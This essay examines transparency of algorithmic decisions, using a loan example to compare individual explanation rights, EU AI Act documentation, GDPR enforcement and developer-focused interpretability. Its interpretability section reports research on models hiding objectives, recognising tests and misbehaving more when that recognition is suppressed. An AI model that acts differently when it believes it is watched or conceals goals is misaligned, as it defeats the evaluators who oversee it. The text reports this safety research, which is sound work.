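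Human reviewers miss some of the machine's errors and add new ones. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. He also points to American federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court freed them from binding guidelines in 2005, and almost doubled in some jurisdictions. He does not expect the people who appeal to be those the system has wronged, because he thinks wealth, knowledge and social class are more likely to decide who appeals. He also argues that reviewers have no easy way to tell honest claims from false ones.

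Some invented figures show how review could backfire. A lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Of the 200 who appeal, 20 are among the wrongly refused. Reviewers correctly reverse 15 of those 20 refusals, but they also reverse 18 of the other 180, which were correct. The number of errors rises:

50 − 15 + 18 = 53

Fifteen wrongly refused people have received loans, and another 30 never appealed. Whether the review was worthwhile depends on how one weighs a wrongful refusal against a loan the borrower will not repay. Huq's argument is strongest if the two count equally. Someone who shares Vredenburgh's view that institutions must answer for their mistakes could reasonably accept a few more bad loans to correct 15 wrongful refusals.

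Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if it matches actual outcomes, so about 20 of every 100 people with a 20% score fail to repay. Huq uses the term more broadly to require, at a minimum, that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet common industry performance standards. It should also comply with due process, privacy and equality, although he leaves the details to later work.

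The evidence for such a right would be test results and training records rather than the reasons for one refusal, and a regulator could examine it far more easily than an applicant could. But an industry standard gives little protection if the whole industry performs badly, and a system can be well calibrated over thousands of people and still be wrong about Catherine Taylor. Requiring accurate records would help her, though no achievable standard would prevent every mistake.

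### The file on a high-risk system

The AI Act contains no right of the kind Huq describes, but it requires companies to prepare much of the evidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 11* text, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. The file has to give national authorities and outside assessors what they need to judge whether the system complies with the law. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out the contents under nine headings:

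1. **General description:** the system's purpose, version, hardware, user interface and instructions, and how it connects to other software.
2. **Development:** the design choices and general logic, what the system optimises for, any models obtained from other companies, and the training data and its origins. This part also covers cybersecurity, human oversight, planned changes, and signed and dated test reports, including tests for discriminatory effects.
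3. **Performance and control:** the system's capabilities and limits, its accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended results, the data it needs as input and the means of human oversight.
4. **Choice of measures:** why the chosen performance measures suit the system.
5. **Risk management:** how the provider identifies and deals with risks.
6. **Changes:** what the provider has altered over the system's lifetime.
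7. **Standards:** which technical standards the provider applied, or how it met the requirements without them.
8. **Declaration:** a copy of the provider's formal statement that the system complies with EU law.
9. **Monitoring after sale:** how the provider will track the system's performance in use.

In the two-group example, the regulator would find the vendor's tests for unequal treatment under the development and performance headings. Those tests might not reveal the gap, because the vendor ran them before the sale, possibly on a different population and without this lender's guidelines. The monitoring plan should show whether the vendor collects results from lenders after the sale.

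Lenders receive a shorter account. The European Commission's *Article 13* page requires instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight. The instructions must include performance for particular groups only "when appropriate" and information that helps explain outputs only "where applicable", which leaves the vendor some room to decide what to tell the lender. But the article also requires the vendor to make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly.

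Article 14 adds a duty to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26, as reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence. In the loan example, an officer who knows that the product performs badly on short credit histories can check those files more carefully, but one who accepts every recommendation provides little oversight, however good the instructions are.

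For most systems on the high-risk list, including those for credit, hiring and public benefits, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* page calls this "internal control". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements. An outside body assesses some biometric systems, chiefly when the provider has not fully applied recognised standards. It examines both the quality management system and the documentation, following the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. A system must be assessed again if the provider substantially modifies it.

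Some deployers have to produce a document of their own. The European Commission's *Article 27* page requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI generally has no such duty. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

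- how, how often and for how long it will use the system
- which groups the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- who will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require it to send them to the people concerned. In similar cases it may reuse an earlier assessment, even one the provider wrote. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that these duties are a minimum, so national authorities may demand a more rigorous assessment from public bodies.

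There is still no settled way to carry out such an assessment. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method that an expert wrote for the Commission's research ethics team. It rates the risk to each right separately, from low to very high, and does not allow the ratings to be averaged, so low risks to other rights cannot offset a serious risk of discrimination. The method is advice for researchers applying for EU funding, not official guidance for banks.

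These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring and, according to an annotated copy of *Article 13*, on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Before December 2027, a European regulator investigating the two-group lender would have to rely on other powers. For example, the training chapter *Transparency towards Stakeholders* describes the audits that data protection authorities can carry out under the GDPR.

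### What model developers must disclose

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began earlier, on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, these developers must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. They must also give a different set of documents to companies that build on the model, and a summary of the training content to the public. Developers that release a model openly, with its weights and architecture, do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities or other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

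*Annex XI* requires the authorities' file to cover the model's tasks, architecture, size and licence, the design of the training process, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power and energy used. The file must also describe any methods for detecting bias in the data.

A voluntary code turns the list into a form. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. It does not list Meta, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way.

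The code's *Model Documentation Form* specifies who may receive each item. The table lists some of these items, along with the public summary of training content and the safety reports that the code requires for the most advanced models. "No" in the last column means the company has no duty to publish the item.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model | Public |
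|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Precise figure | Range | Range | No |
| Training method and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No | No |
| Steps to detect bias in training data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Computing power used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | No |
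| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety report | Full report | No direct duty | No | Summary, where needed to address risk |

Companies that build on a model should receive the information meant for them without asking. Authorities get theirs only when the AI Office requests it, so a national authority has to go through that office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary.

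This arrangement could cause trouble for the vendor in the loan example. The vendor's own file must cover possible discriminatory effects, yet the form does not entitle it to the developer's account of handling bias in the training data. The vendor is supposed to receive enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but the minimum contents listed on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page do not include error rates or differences between groups. The vendor will have to test its product on loan files itself.

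*Article 55* adds duties for models with systemic risk, those whose reach or capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. *Annex XI* requires their documentation to include test methods and results. Under the code, they send the AI Office a safety report describing the risks they examined and why they consider them acceptable. The code concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a safety report is unlikely to show whether a lender's product treats two groups differently.

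### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model developers since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The power to evaluate matters because the Commission does not have to rely on the developer's own description of a model. It can ask for access and appoint independent experts to test the model.

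Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The European Commission has also published guidelines on how it interprets the rules. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*.

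Companies that build on a model can report its developer to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers breaches of the developer's duties, including the duty to share documentation. The vendor of the lending product could use this channel if the developer withheld information. The applicant cannot use it because she is not a downstream provider.

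### California and the White House accord

California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, gives the public a larger role by requiring large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report in which they summarise their risk assessments and state how far they involved outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details.

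State officials also receive information that the public does not see. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law concerns disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage, so it would not reveal the gap between the two groups of loan applicants. It also does not require an outside audit.

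AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its voluntary commitments include the use of outside auditors. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

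An auditor could check a company's claims about itself. How useful that is will depend on what the auditor may examine, whether it can publish unwelcome findings and who can dismiss it. The companies will choose their own auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The accord is voluntary, unlike the Commission's powers.

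### Who checks the file

The obvious weakness of Europe's system is that companies write the documents regulators will use to judge them. A vendor can choose tests that its product will pass, just as a lender can choose a reassuring explanation. Audits have found many published model cards incomplete, which gives some reason for concern. Even documents written honestly can mislead if they are out of date. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a hospital that changes the model behind a diagnostic tool without updating the documents. The regulator might then order safeguards that make no sense for the new model.

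Defenders of the system can reply that a regulator, unlike an applicant, can check whether the file is accurate. Market surveillance authorities can obtain data sets and, in some cases, source code. The Act also allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. If self-assessment works badly, the Commission can use Article 43 to require outside assessment, without a new law, for credit, hiring and the other listed uses. These are good replies if someone inspects enough files that companies expect to be inspected.

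Inspections require staff, and Metikoš complains that authorities are overwhelmed. This weakens the case for individual explanations when companies claim trade secrecy, but it equally weakens the case for relying on regulators for everything else. The Act allows for a shortage of assessors by requiring the Commission to consider whether outside bodies have enough capacity before it extends outside assessment.

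But regulators can do more with each hour of work. One investigation of the two-group lender could change how every later applicant is treated, whereas thousands of successful requests for explanations might not reduce the gap. A regulator can also choose to inspect the largest lenders first. Inspections help only with problems that show up in the records examined, though, and a busy regulator will probably overlook a small lender or a rare kind of mistake.

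Secrecy is harder to defend. High-risk systems will appear in a public database, but confidentiality rules protect the detailed information that authorities obtain. A company will disclose more to officials who must keep its secrets, and publishing some details would help people cheat. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a university's system for detecting exam cheating, which students could evade if they knew how it worked. Edwards and Veale think this worry is overstated in many cases. They also wanted non-governmental organisations to be able to review systems, but the Act gives these organisations no general right to see the technical file.

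Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a regulator missed the gap between the two groups or found it and did nothing. The regulator could fix this without publishing the whole file. It could publish the lender's approval rates for each group, which would reveal neither the vendor's code nor any applicant's finances, and explain why it did or did not act.

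## The case for linking the two kinds of transparency

A refused applicant can spot a stranger's debts in her file, but she can't see a gap in how two groups are treated. Regulators can measure such gaps but rarely open individual files. Some scholars therefore want the law to inform both, and to connect the information each receives so that each can make up for what the other misses.

### Three reasons to regulate a decision

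Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks governing algorithms is hard partly because people disagree about why they should be governed. Her paper *Binary Governance* (2019) distinguishes three concerns.

The instrumental concern is that systems make mistakes and discriminate, and that regulation should prevent this, often through audits, technical requirements or oversight boards. Kaminski considers this the dominant reason people give for regulating.

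The dignitary concern is about how a decision treats the person. One version, mainly European, is that letting a machine decide about people treats them as objects. Another is that a system that judges someone by what is true of similar people fails to treat her as an individual. A third, more familiar to Americans, is about autonomy. Profiling narrows the choices a person sees, and a company that profiles her secretly can manipulate her.

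The justificatory concern is whether the decision-making system is legitimate, which is close to the idea of the rule of law. *Binary Governance* gives the example of a driver who is speeding on the way to hospital. A human can see that the destination matters, but a machine may not take it into account.

If the lender's product made no errors and treated both groups alike, it would meet the instrumental concern, but a refused applicant could still complain that nobody gave her a reason or listened when she said she had missed the payments while in hospital. Giving every applicant a careful hearing might leave a 15-point gap between groups unchanged. Kaminski concludes that no single approach can meet all three concerns. She proposes combining individual due process rights with "collaborative governance", in which regulators and companies work out the rules and checks together.

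Her categories help explain why the first two camps don't address each other's arguments. Vredenburgh's argument for reasons is largely justificatory, while Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision is instrumental. Someone who cares only about error rates might still ask why individual rights are worth the trouble. Kaminski answers that companies that help write their own rules need watching, and that the GDPR mostly leaves campaign groups and outside experts out of the process. Individual rights therefore have to play a "dual role", serving the person and also letting the public see what companies and regulators are doing. She adds that the public may respond better to one person's story of discrimination than to an agency's statistics. Her answer depends on a defect in the GDPR, though, because regulators would have less need of individual complaints if outsiders could inspect systems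 directly.

Kaminski also expects the two approaches to conflict at times. The loan example suggests one way this could happen. An officer who makes an exception for the applicant who was in hospital treats her as an individual. But if officers make such exceptions more readily for group A, they widen the gap the regulator is trying to close.

### One assessment, several explanations

The GDPR already requires a document that could serve both regulators and the people affected. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, the risks and the measures against them. Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, argue that lawyers have focused too narrowly on the right to explanation. They want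 organisations to use the assessment to produce "multi-layered explanations". To assess the risks, a lender has to find out how its system treats people, and it could then tell those people what it found.

An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, names the layers: general information about the algorithm, explanations for groups, and the legal justification of individual decisions. For the loan, they might look like this:

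| Layer | What the lender could report | What the applicant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Software reads the payslips, bank statements, covering letter and credit report, then recommends a decision to a loan officer | Check those documents before applying |
| Group explanation | The lender approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B | Ask why, or take the figures to a regulator or campaign group |
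| Justification of her refusal | The credit report lists missed payments, and the lender states why it may lawfully treat them as a sign of risk | Dispute the entry, or dispute the rule |

She gains most from the middle layer, since a refusal letter would not normally include it. The lender can supply it only if it knows each applicant's group, but EU law restricts collecting sensitive data such as ethnicity.

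Kaminski and Malgieri describe explanation as a circular process rather than a fixed statement. Suppose 30 people refused loans report that their files contain someone else's debts. The lender traces the errors to a step that matches credit records by name, adds a check on date of birth, and revises its assessment. Later applicants benefit without having to complain.

This is a lot to expect of the lender, because the GDPR has no general rule that organisations must publish their assessments. According to *Binary Governance*, an impact assessment should be a conversation between the company, the regulator and the people affected or their representatives, but under the GDPR companies largely use it internally or, at most, with regulators. A lender that discovered a 15-point gap would have an obvious reason not to disclose the middle layer. Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledge that the assessments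 have shortcomings and propose a model for organisations to follow.

### When the deployer does not have the answer

Even a willing lender can explain only what it knows. Simona Demkova, a legal scholar at Leiden University, sees this as the main flaw in Article 86 of the AI Act, which lets affected people demand an explanation only from the deployer. Her example in MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* is ETIAS, the EU's system for authorising travel by visitors who do not need a visa. An officer who refuses a traveller after a search in the system could probably satisfy Article 86 by saying that the search led to the refusal and that a person checked the result. But the officer cannot tell whether the result came from discriminatory profiling, so the traveller learns nothing that would help her defence.

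Demkova proposes interpreting Article 86 together with the Act's other duties, which cover a system from design to use. Deployers would have to obtain enough information about how the system operates, and could ask the developer whether the system's use may have led to discrimination. In the ETIAS case, the officer might have to consult Frontex, the EU border agency, which she describes as the provider of the algorithm. If the developer claimed a trade secret, the data protection authority should at least be able to see the information.

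The case is stronger for public bodies than for private lenders. Public authorities must give reasons that let people judge their chances on appeal and let courts review the decision. Demkova argues that an authority cannot do this without understanding the software it relied on. A private lender has no such general duty, so a loan applicant would have to base a claim on the words "clear and meaningful" in Article 86.

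Article 86 gives way to existing EU rights. Demkova treats this rule as a reason to read the article in light of the duty to give reasons, but a government lawyer could use it to argue that Article 86 does not apply wherever that duty does. *Right to explanation*, a post on the AI Laws blog, finds that the rule leaves Article 86 only "limited scope" beside the GDPR. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, issued after Demkova wrote, supports her view that an explanation must help people contest a decision. It does not settle whether a deployer must question its supplier, because Dun & Bradstreet had produced the score itself.

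In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about suppliers in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which often have less power and fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. It also found gaps in redress. Several regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them, and people are often unaware that AI is affecting them.

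The committee wants an AI Bill and a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The findings rest on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. These are good evidence of a problem but do not measure how often contracts shift liability. In the loan example, a contract that makes the lender liable for every wrongful refusal gives the vendor less reason to investigate when the lender asks what went wrong.

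The committee reported seven months after Britain loosened its own rule on automated decisions. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), UK law has allowed significant decisions without human involvement since 5 February 2026, provided that safeguards are in place and the decisions don't use especially sensitive data. British applicants now depend more on those safeguards and on whoever enforces them.

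### From drivers' complaints to a fine

The Uber case is the clearest recent example of individual complaints leading to an investigation of a whole system. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed a collective complaint with the French authority for more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

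The Dutch authority's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Board, gives two grounds for the fine. Uber broke the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions in Article 22, and it did not give drivers enough information about such decisions, as Article 13 requires. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or ratings that were too low, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. According to CNIL, the authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions.

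The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. Uber has stopped the practices behind the latest fine but has appealed. A spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said Uber's policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

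The fine did begin with the people affected, though 171 of them acted together through an association. It took about six years and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The case also does not show that explanations help people to complain. A driver whose account stops working knows that something has happened, and one of the drivers' complaints was that Uber had told them too little.

### From the authority back to the applicant

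The link can also work in the other direction, when an authority checks what a company told someone. In its letter, the company told the applicant that it refused her because of missed payments. An authority could obtain her file, remove the missed payments and run the product again, many times if its answers vary. In a separate test, it could correct only the grammar in her covering letter. If correcting the grammar turned refusals into approvals and removing the missed payments did not, the authority would have good grounds to doubt the company's explanation. It would still need to check whether her other debts were enough on their own for a refusal.

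*Dun & Bradstreet* helps by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to show the information to an authority or court. But the authority may have to collect records from the lender, the vendor and the model developer, and some may be deleted before it asks for them. The AI Act's general minimum for keeping a high-risk system's logs is six months, while the Uber case took six years.

Comparing letters with the regulator's figures could reveal something that neither shows alone. Suppose the authority sorts the refusals in the two-group example, where each group had 5,000 applicants, by the main reason in each letter:

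| Main reason given | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 400 (8% of applicants) | 1,100 (22%) |
| Any other reason | 1,600 (32%) | 1,650 (33%) |
| All refusals | 2,000 (40%) | 2,750 (55%) |

Refusals for a short credit history account for 14 points of the 15-point gap between the groups. The authority now knows which rule to examine, and can ask whether a short history predicts missed repayments well enough to justify the difference. The approval rates alone would not have identified that rule. However, the table relies on the reasons given in the letters. If those reasons are false, the authority will investigate the wrong rule, so it should first test a sample of the letters.

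### Two sets of paperwork

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifically requires anyone to draw up such a table. The lender's customer service staff might write the letters while its compliance department writes the impact assessment and the vendor keeps the technical file. Oversight is divided too, because GDPR complaints go to the data protection authority, while the financial supervisor normally enforces the AI Act against regulated lenders. Each office could find its own documents in order and still miss the problem.

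The AI Act does link the two kinds of transparency in some places. Deployers must use the vendor's instructions when they carry out a data protection impact assessment, and public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation kept under the Act. People can also complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account, though Demkova considers this right insignificant. These provisions make a comparison possible, but an official still has to decide to make one.

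Kaminski and Malgieri propose drawing both kinds of explanation from one assessment. That should help a careless lender notice when its letters and its figures disagree, but it will do little about a lender that would rather not check. In a later article, *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, they examine a shift in privacy and AI law towards giving affected groups a part in governance. A group with such a role could ask the lender for a comparison of its letters and figures. The UK committee's proposal for a new regulator could also help, if the same office received the complaints and supervised the companies.

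Kaminski's own answer in 2019 was that campaigners and journalists would have to combine what individuals learn into an account of the whole system. She expected this to be costly and slow, but perhaps possible over time. *Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights* likewise argues that people get more from their right to see their data when they use it together, although it finds that the GDPR's empowerment of individuals is still "severely limited".

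The Uber case supports this answer for some kinds of wrongdoing. Whether a human reviewed a deactivation is a question about Uber's procedures, so investigators could answer it without comparing groups of drivers. The lending gap is harder to prove because refusal letters are not enough without the lender's records. An association could use the letters to persuade an authority to inspect those records, but only the authority could make the comparison.

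## The case for serving developers first, and whom current work serves

Complaints, inspections and fines all come after a system has made decisions about people. Many researchers at AI companies want to use interpretability earlier. They think it should serve developers and safety evaluators first, by helping them find dangerous or dishonest behaviour before any bank or employer uses the model. Loan applicants and regulators would also benefit, but the explanations would be written mainly for developers and evaluators.

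### A fault found before release

The best-known statement of this view is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He compares training a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but do not write the rules the model ends up following. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei would like developers to have something like a brain scan for new models, which would probably reveal any tendency to lie or seek power, or any weakness that lets users get round the safeguards. Developers would then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor repeats an MRI during treatment.

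The main reason to serve developers first is that one model can sit behind many products, so a correction made before release protects people who would never ask for an explanation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes a fault in which grammatical errors turned an approval into a refusal. Suppose 20 lenders use products built on the same model, each lender assesses 10,000 applications a year, and bad grammar turns an approval into a refusal for 1 application in 200. That makes 1,000 refusals a year. Each applicant might receive a letter citing only her credit score, but if the developer corrects the fault before release, none of them has to find it.

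But nobody needs to look inside the model to find this particular fault. A tester can write pairs of applications that differ only in their grammar and compare the results. If the fault changes 1 result in 200, the chance that n pairs will reveal it at least once is

1 − (199/200)ⁿ

This comes to about 39% for 100 pairs and more than 99% for 1,000. A vendor or a regulator could run and repeat such tests as well as the developer could. The example is a good argument for testing early, but a weaker one for putting developers ahead of other readers.

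Developers have a better claim when a model might behave differently under test. Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. If a model can hide what it is doing, evidence from inside it becomes more valuable, and usually only the developer can collect that evidence. A refusal letter is of little use to the person refused if the model misreports its reasons, and regulators learn little from test results if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. On this argument, developers should be served first because explanations for everyone else depend on their work.

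Amodei does not want governments to mandate interpretability tests yet, because it is unclear what such a law should require companies to do. He would instead have companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. His reason is fair while the methods are immature, though a chief executive might be expected to prefer disclosure to compulsory testing. Disclosure would at least show a regulator which faults a company had looked for.

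### What the laboratories look for

To test its methods, Anthropic had one team deliberately train a problem into a model and other teams try to find it. According to Anthropic's paper on the exercise, three of the four teams found the problem, a hidden objective, and Amodei reports that interpretability tools helped some of them. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would. One exercise with four teams cannot measure how much access matters, but the result is discouraging for an outside auditor with no more access than that team had.

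Anthropic's stated goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself is more cautious and expects a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic method within five to ten years of 2025. By 2025 Anthropic had identified more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion.

Other laboratories describe similar aims. OpenAI presented its 2025 research on simpler, more readable networks as a way to improve oversight and get early warning of unsafe behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said late that year that it would focus on practical problems in making advanced AI safe, rather than trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Neither programme's main purpose was to explain decisions to the people they affect.

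System cards show how this research informs decisions about a model. An early example is Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Anthropic could use this finding to judge how far to trust its other results, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test than it will in use.

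An applicant refused a loan would learn very little from that card. It reports tests for bias, but these use standard sets of questions rather than payslips and credit reports. She could learn that the developer looked for dishonesty, but not how a vendor's lending product treats a covering letter.

### Who uses explanation tools

Developers were already the main users of explanation tools before frontier models became common. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Most of the organisations that had deployed such tools used them to help their own machine learning engineers debug models. Few had built anything for the people their models affected.

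That study describes an older generation of systems, and no later survey of the same kind seems to have replaced it. Newer work reaches a similar conclusion, though it relies more on argument and literature than on counting users. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that the outputs of explanation methods are aimed at developers and alien to people without machine learning experience. It also cites research in which tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the ones they normally worked with. If lawyers find these explanations unfamiliar, loan applicants probably will too. The paper criticizes companies for often treating these methods as enough to comply with the law.

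In 2016, DARPA, an American defence research agency, launched a programme that made "explainable AI" a formal research field. It aimed to help users, rather than engineers, understand a system well enough to trust it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have never agreed on whom explanations are for. Some projects try to win users' trust, some give developers debugging tools, and others try to satisfy regulators, so success is hard to judge.

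Afroogh and colleagues rely on a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Hoffman sorted their explanations into seven types, from pointing out surface features of the input to letting the user interact with the system and adapt it. The interactive type helped people most to make sense of a system, but researchers used it least. An interactive explanation might let the applicant remove the missed payments from a copy of her file and see what the product then recommends, which a fixed list of factors does not allow.

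The paper's remedy would leave the applicant even further from an explanation. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to verify and certify a system's performance, instead of adding explanations afterwards. They would keep research on models' internal workings as a technical discipline, but would not present its results as explanations of the outside world. This position is consistent and would suit developers and regulators. The applicant would know that experts had certified the product, but not why it had recommended refusing her.

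Even guidance meant to widen the audience for explanations tends to reach only as far as professionals who use AI, such as loan officers. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, draws on the institute's work with companies. It advises data scientists, business leaders, regulators and "end users", whom it calls the ultimate beneficiaries of explainable AI. These end users are clinicians, loan officers and other experts. The paper acknowledges that patients and citizens deserve explanations, but it has no guidelines for them as a group.

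Serving the loan officer can still help the applicant if the officer uses the explanation to catch mistakes. But Ramachandram and colleagues cite a study that gives some reason to doubt he will. In the study, laypeople's trust depended on whether an explanation matched the model, whereas experts' trust depended on whether it matched what they already believed. A loan officer expects low credit scores to lead to refusals, so an explanation that cites a low score will seem right to him even when the applicant's grammar caused the refusal.

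### Lawyers and engineers

Explanations written for engineers might still satisfy the law, and lenders could then use them in answers to applicants. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) worked out what European law would require of an explanation method in areas including data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company directors and others who act on someone else's behalf. The requirements differed by area, and existing methods fell short mainly on correctness and on stating how confident one can be in an explanation.

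Those two shortcomings would matter a good deal to the applicant, because she may build her whole complaint on the one reason she receives, and she can't tell from the letter whether that reason is firm or a rough estimate. An engineer who gets a misleading attribution score, by contrast, can run another test the same afternoon.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed legal scholars technical explanations of automated decisions and asked for their reasoning. The scholars' views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the study could not identify a GDPR-compliant method among those it presented. Some of the scholars may have misunderstood technical properties of the explanations. This is a reason not to rely on lawyers alone to judge such methods, since a fluent but inaccurate explanation could impress them too.

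*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to give lawyers and engineers a common vocabulary. It lists properties that researchers ascribe to explanation methods, then identifies which of them the AI Act requires, first from the literal text and then in light of court rulings, regulators' guidance and scholarship. It matches the two lists to rank the methods by their potential for legal compliance. A company could use such a ranking to choose software, but not to establish that a given letter is accurate. A method may be faithful for one model and unfaithful for another, and Shanklin and colleagues showed that two reasonable tests of faithfulness can disagree about the same pair of explanations.

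The same paper notes that the law does not always require a fully personal explanation. It may be enough to write for an "average" customer, in which case lenders would not have to tailor every letter to its reader's education. After the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, though, only the wording can be general. The content of an explanation under the GDPR must still concern the procedure actually applied to the individual applicant's data.

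### The patient who was not in the room

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, trace part of the problem to the design of the AI Act, which extends the EU's product-safety rules, which cover lifts and machinery, to software. Product-safety law places duties on whoever makes a product and whoever puts it to use. The Act treats the people affected as people to protect, but it gives them no say in how the system works and relies on the provider and deployer to look after their interests.

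The paper's case is a hospital tool that helps clinicians decide which patients can leave intensive care when beds run short. The tool predicts how much longer each patient will need to stay and the risks of death and readmission. For each prediction, a chart uses SHAP scores to show the five most important factors over several hours, coloured by whether they lengthen or shorten the expected stay.

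Hummel and colleagues list what each party wants from the tool:

| Party | Role in the Act | What the researchers say it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | Provider | Reliability, performance |
| Hospital management | Deployer | Acceptance by staff, legal compliance |
| Clinicians | No defined role of their own, though the Act requires trained people to oversee the system | Interpretability, ease of use, an appropriate degree of trust |
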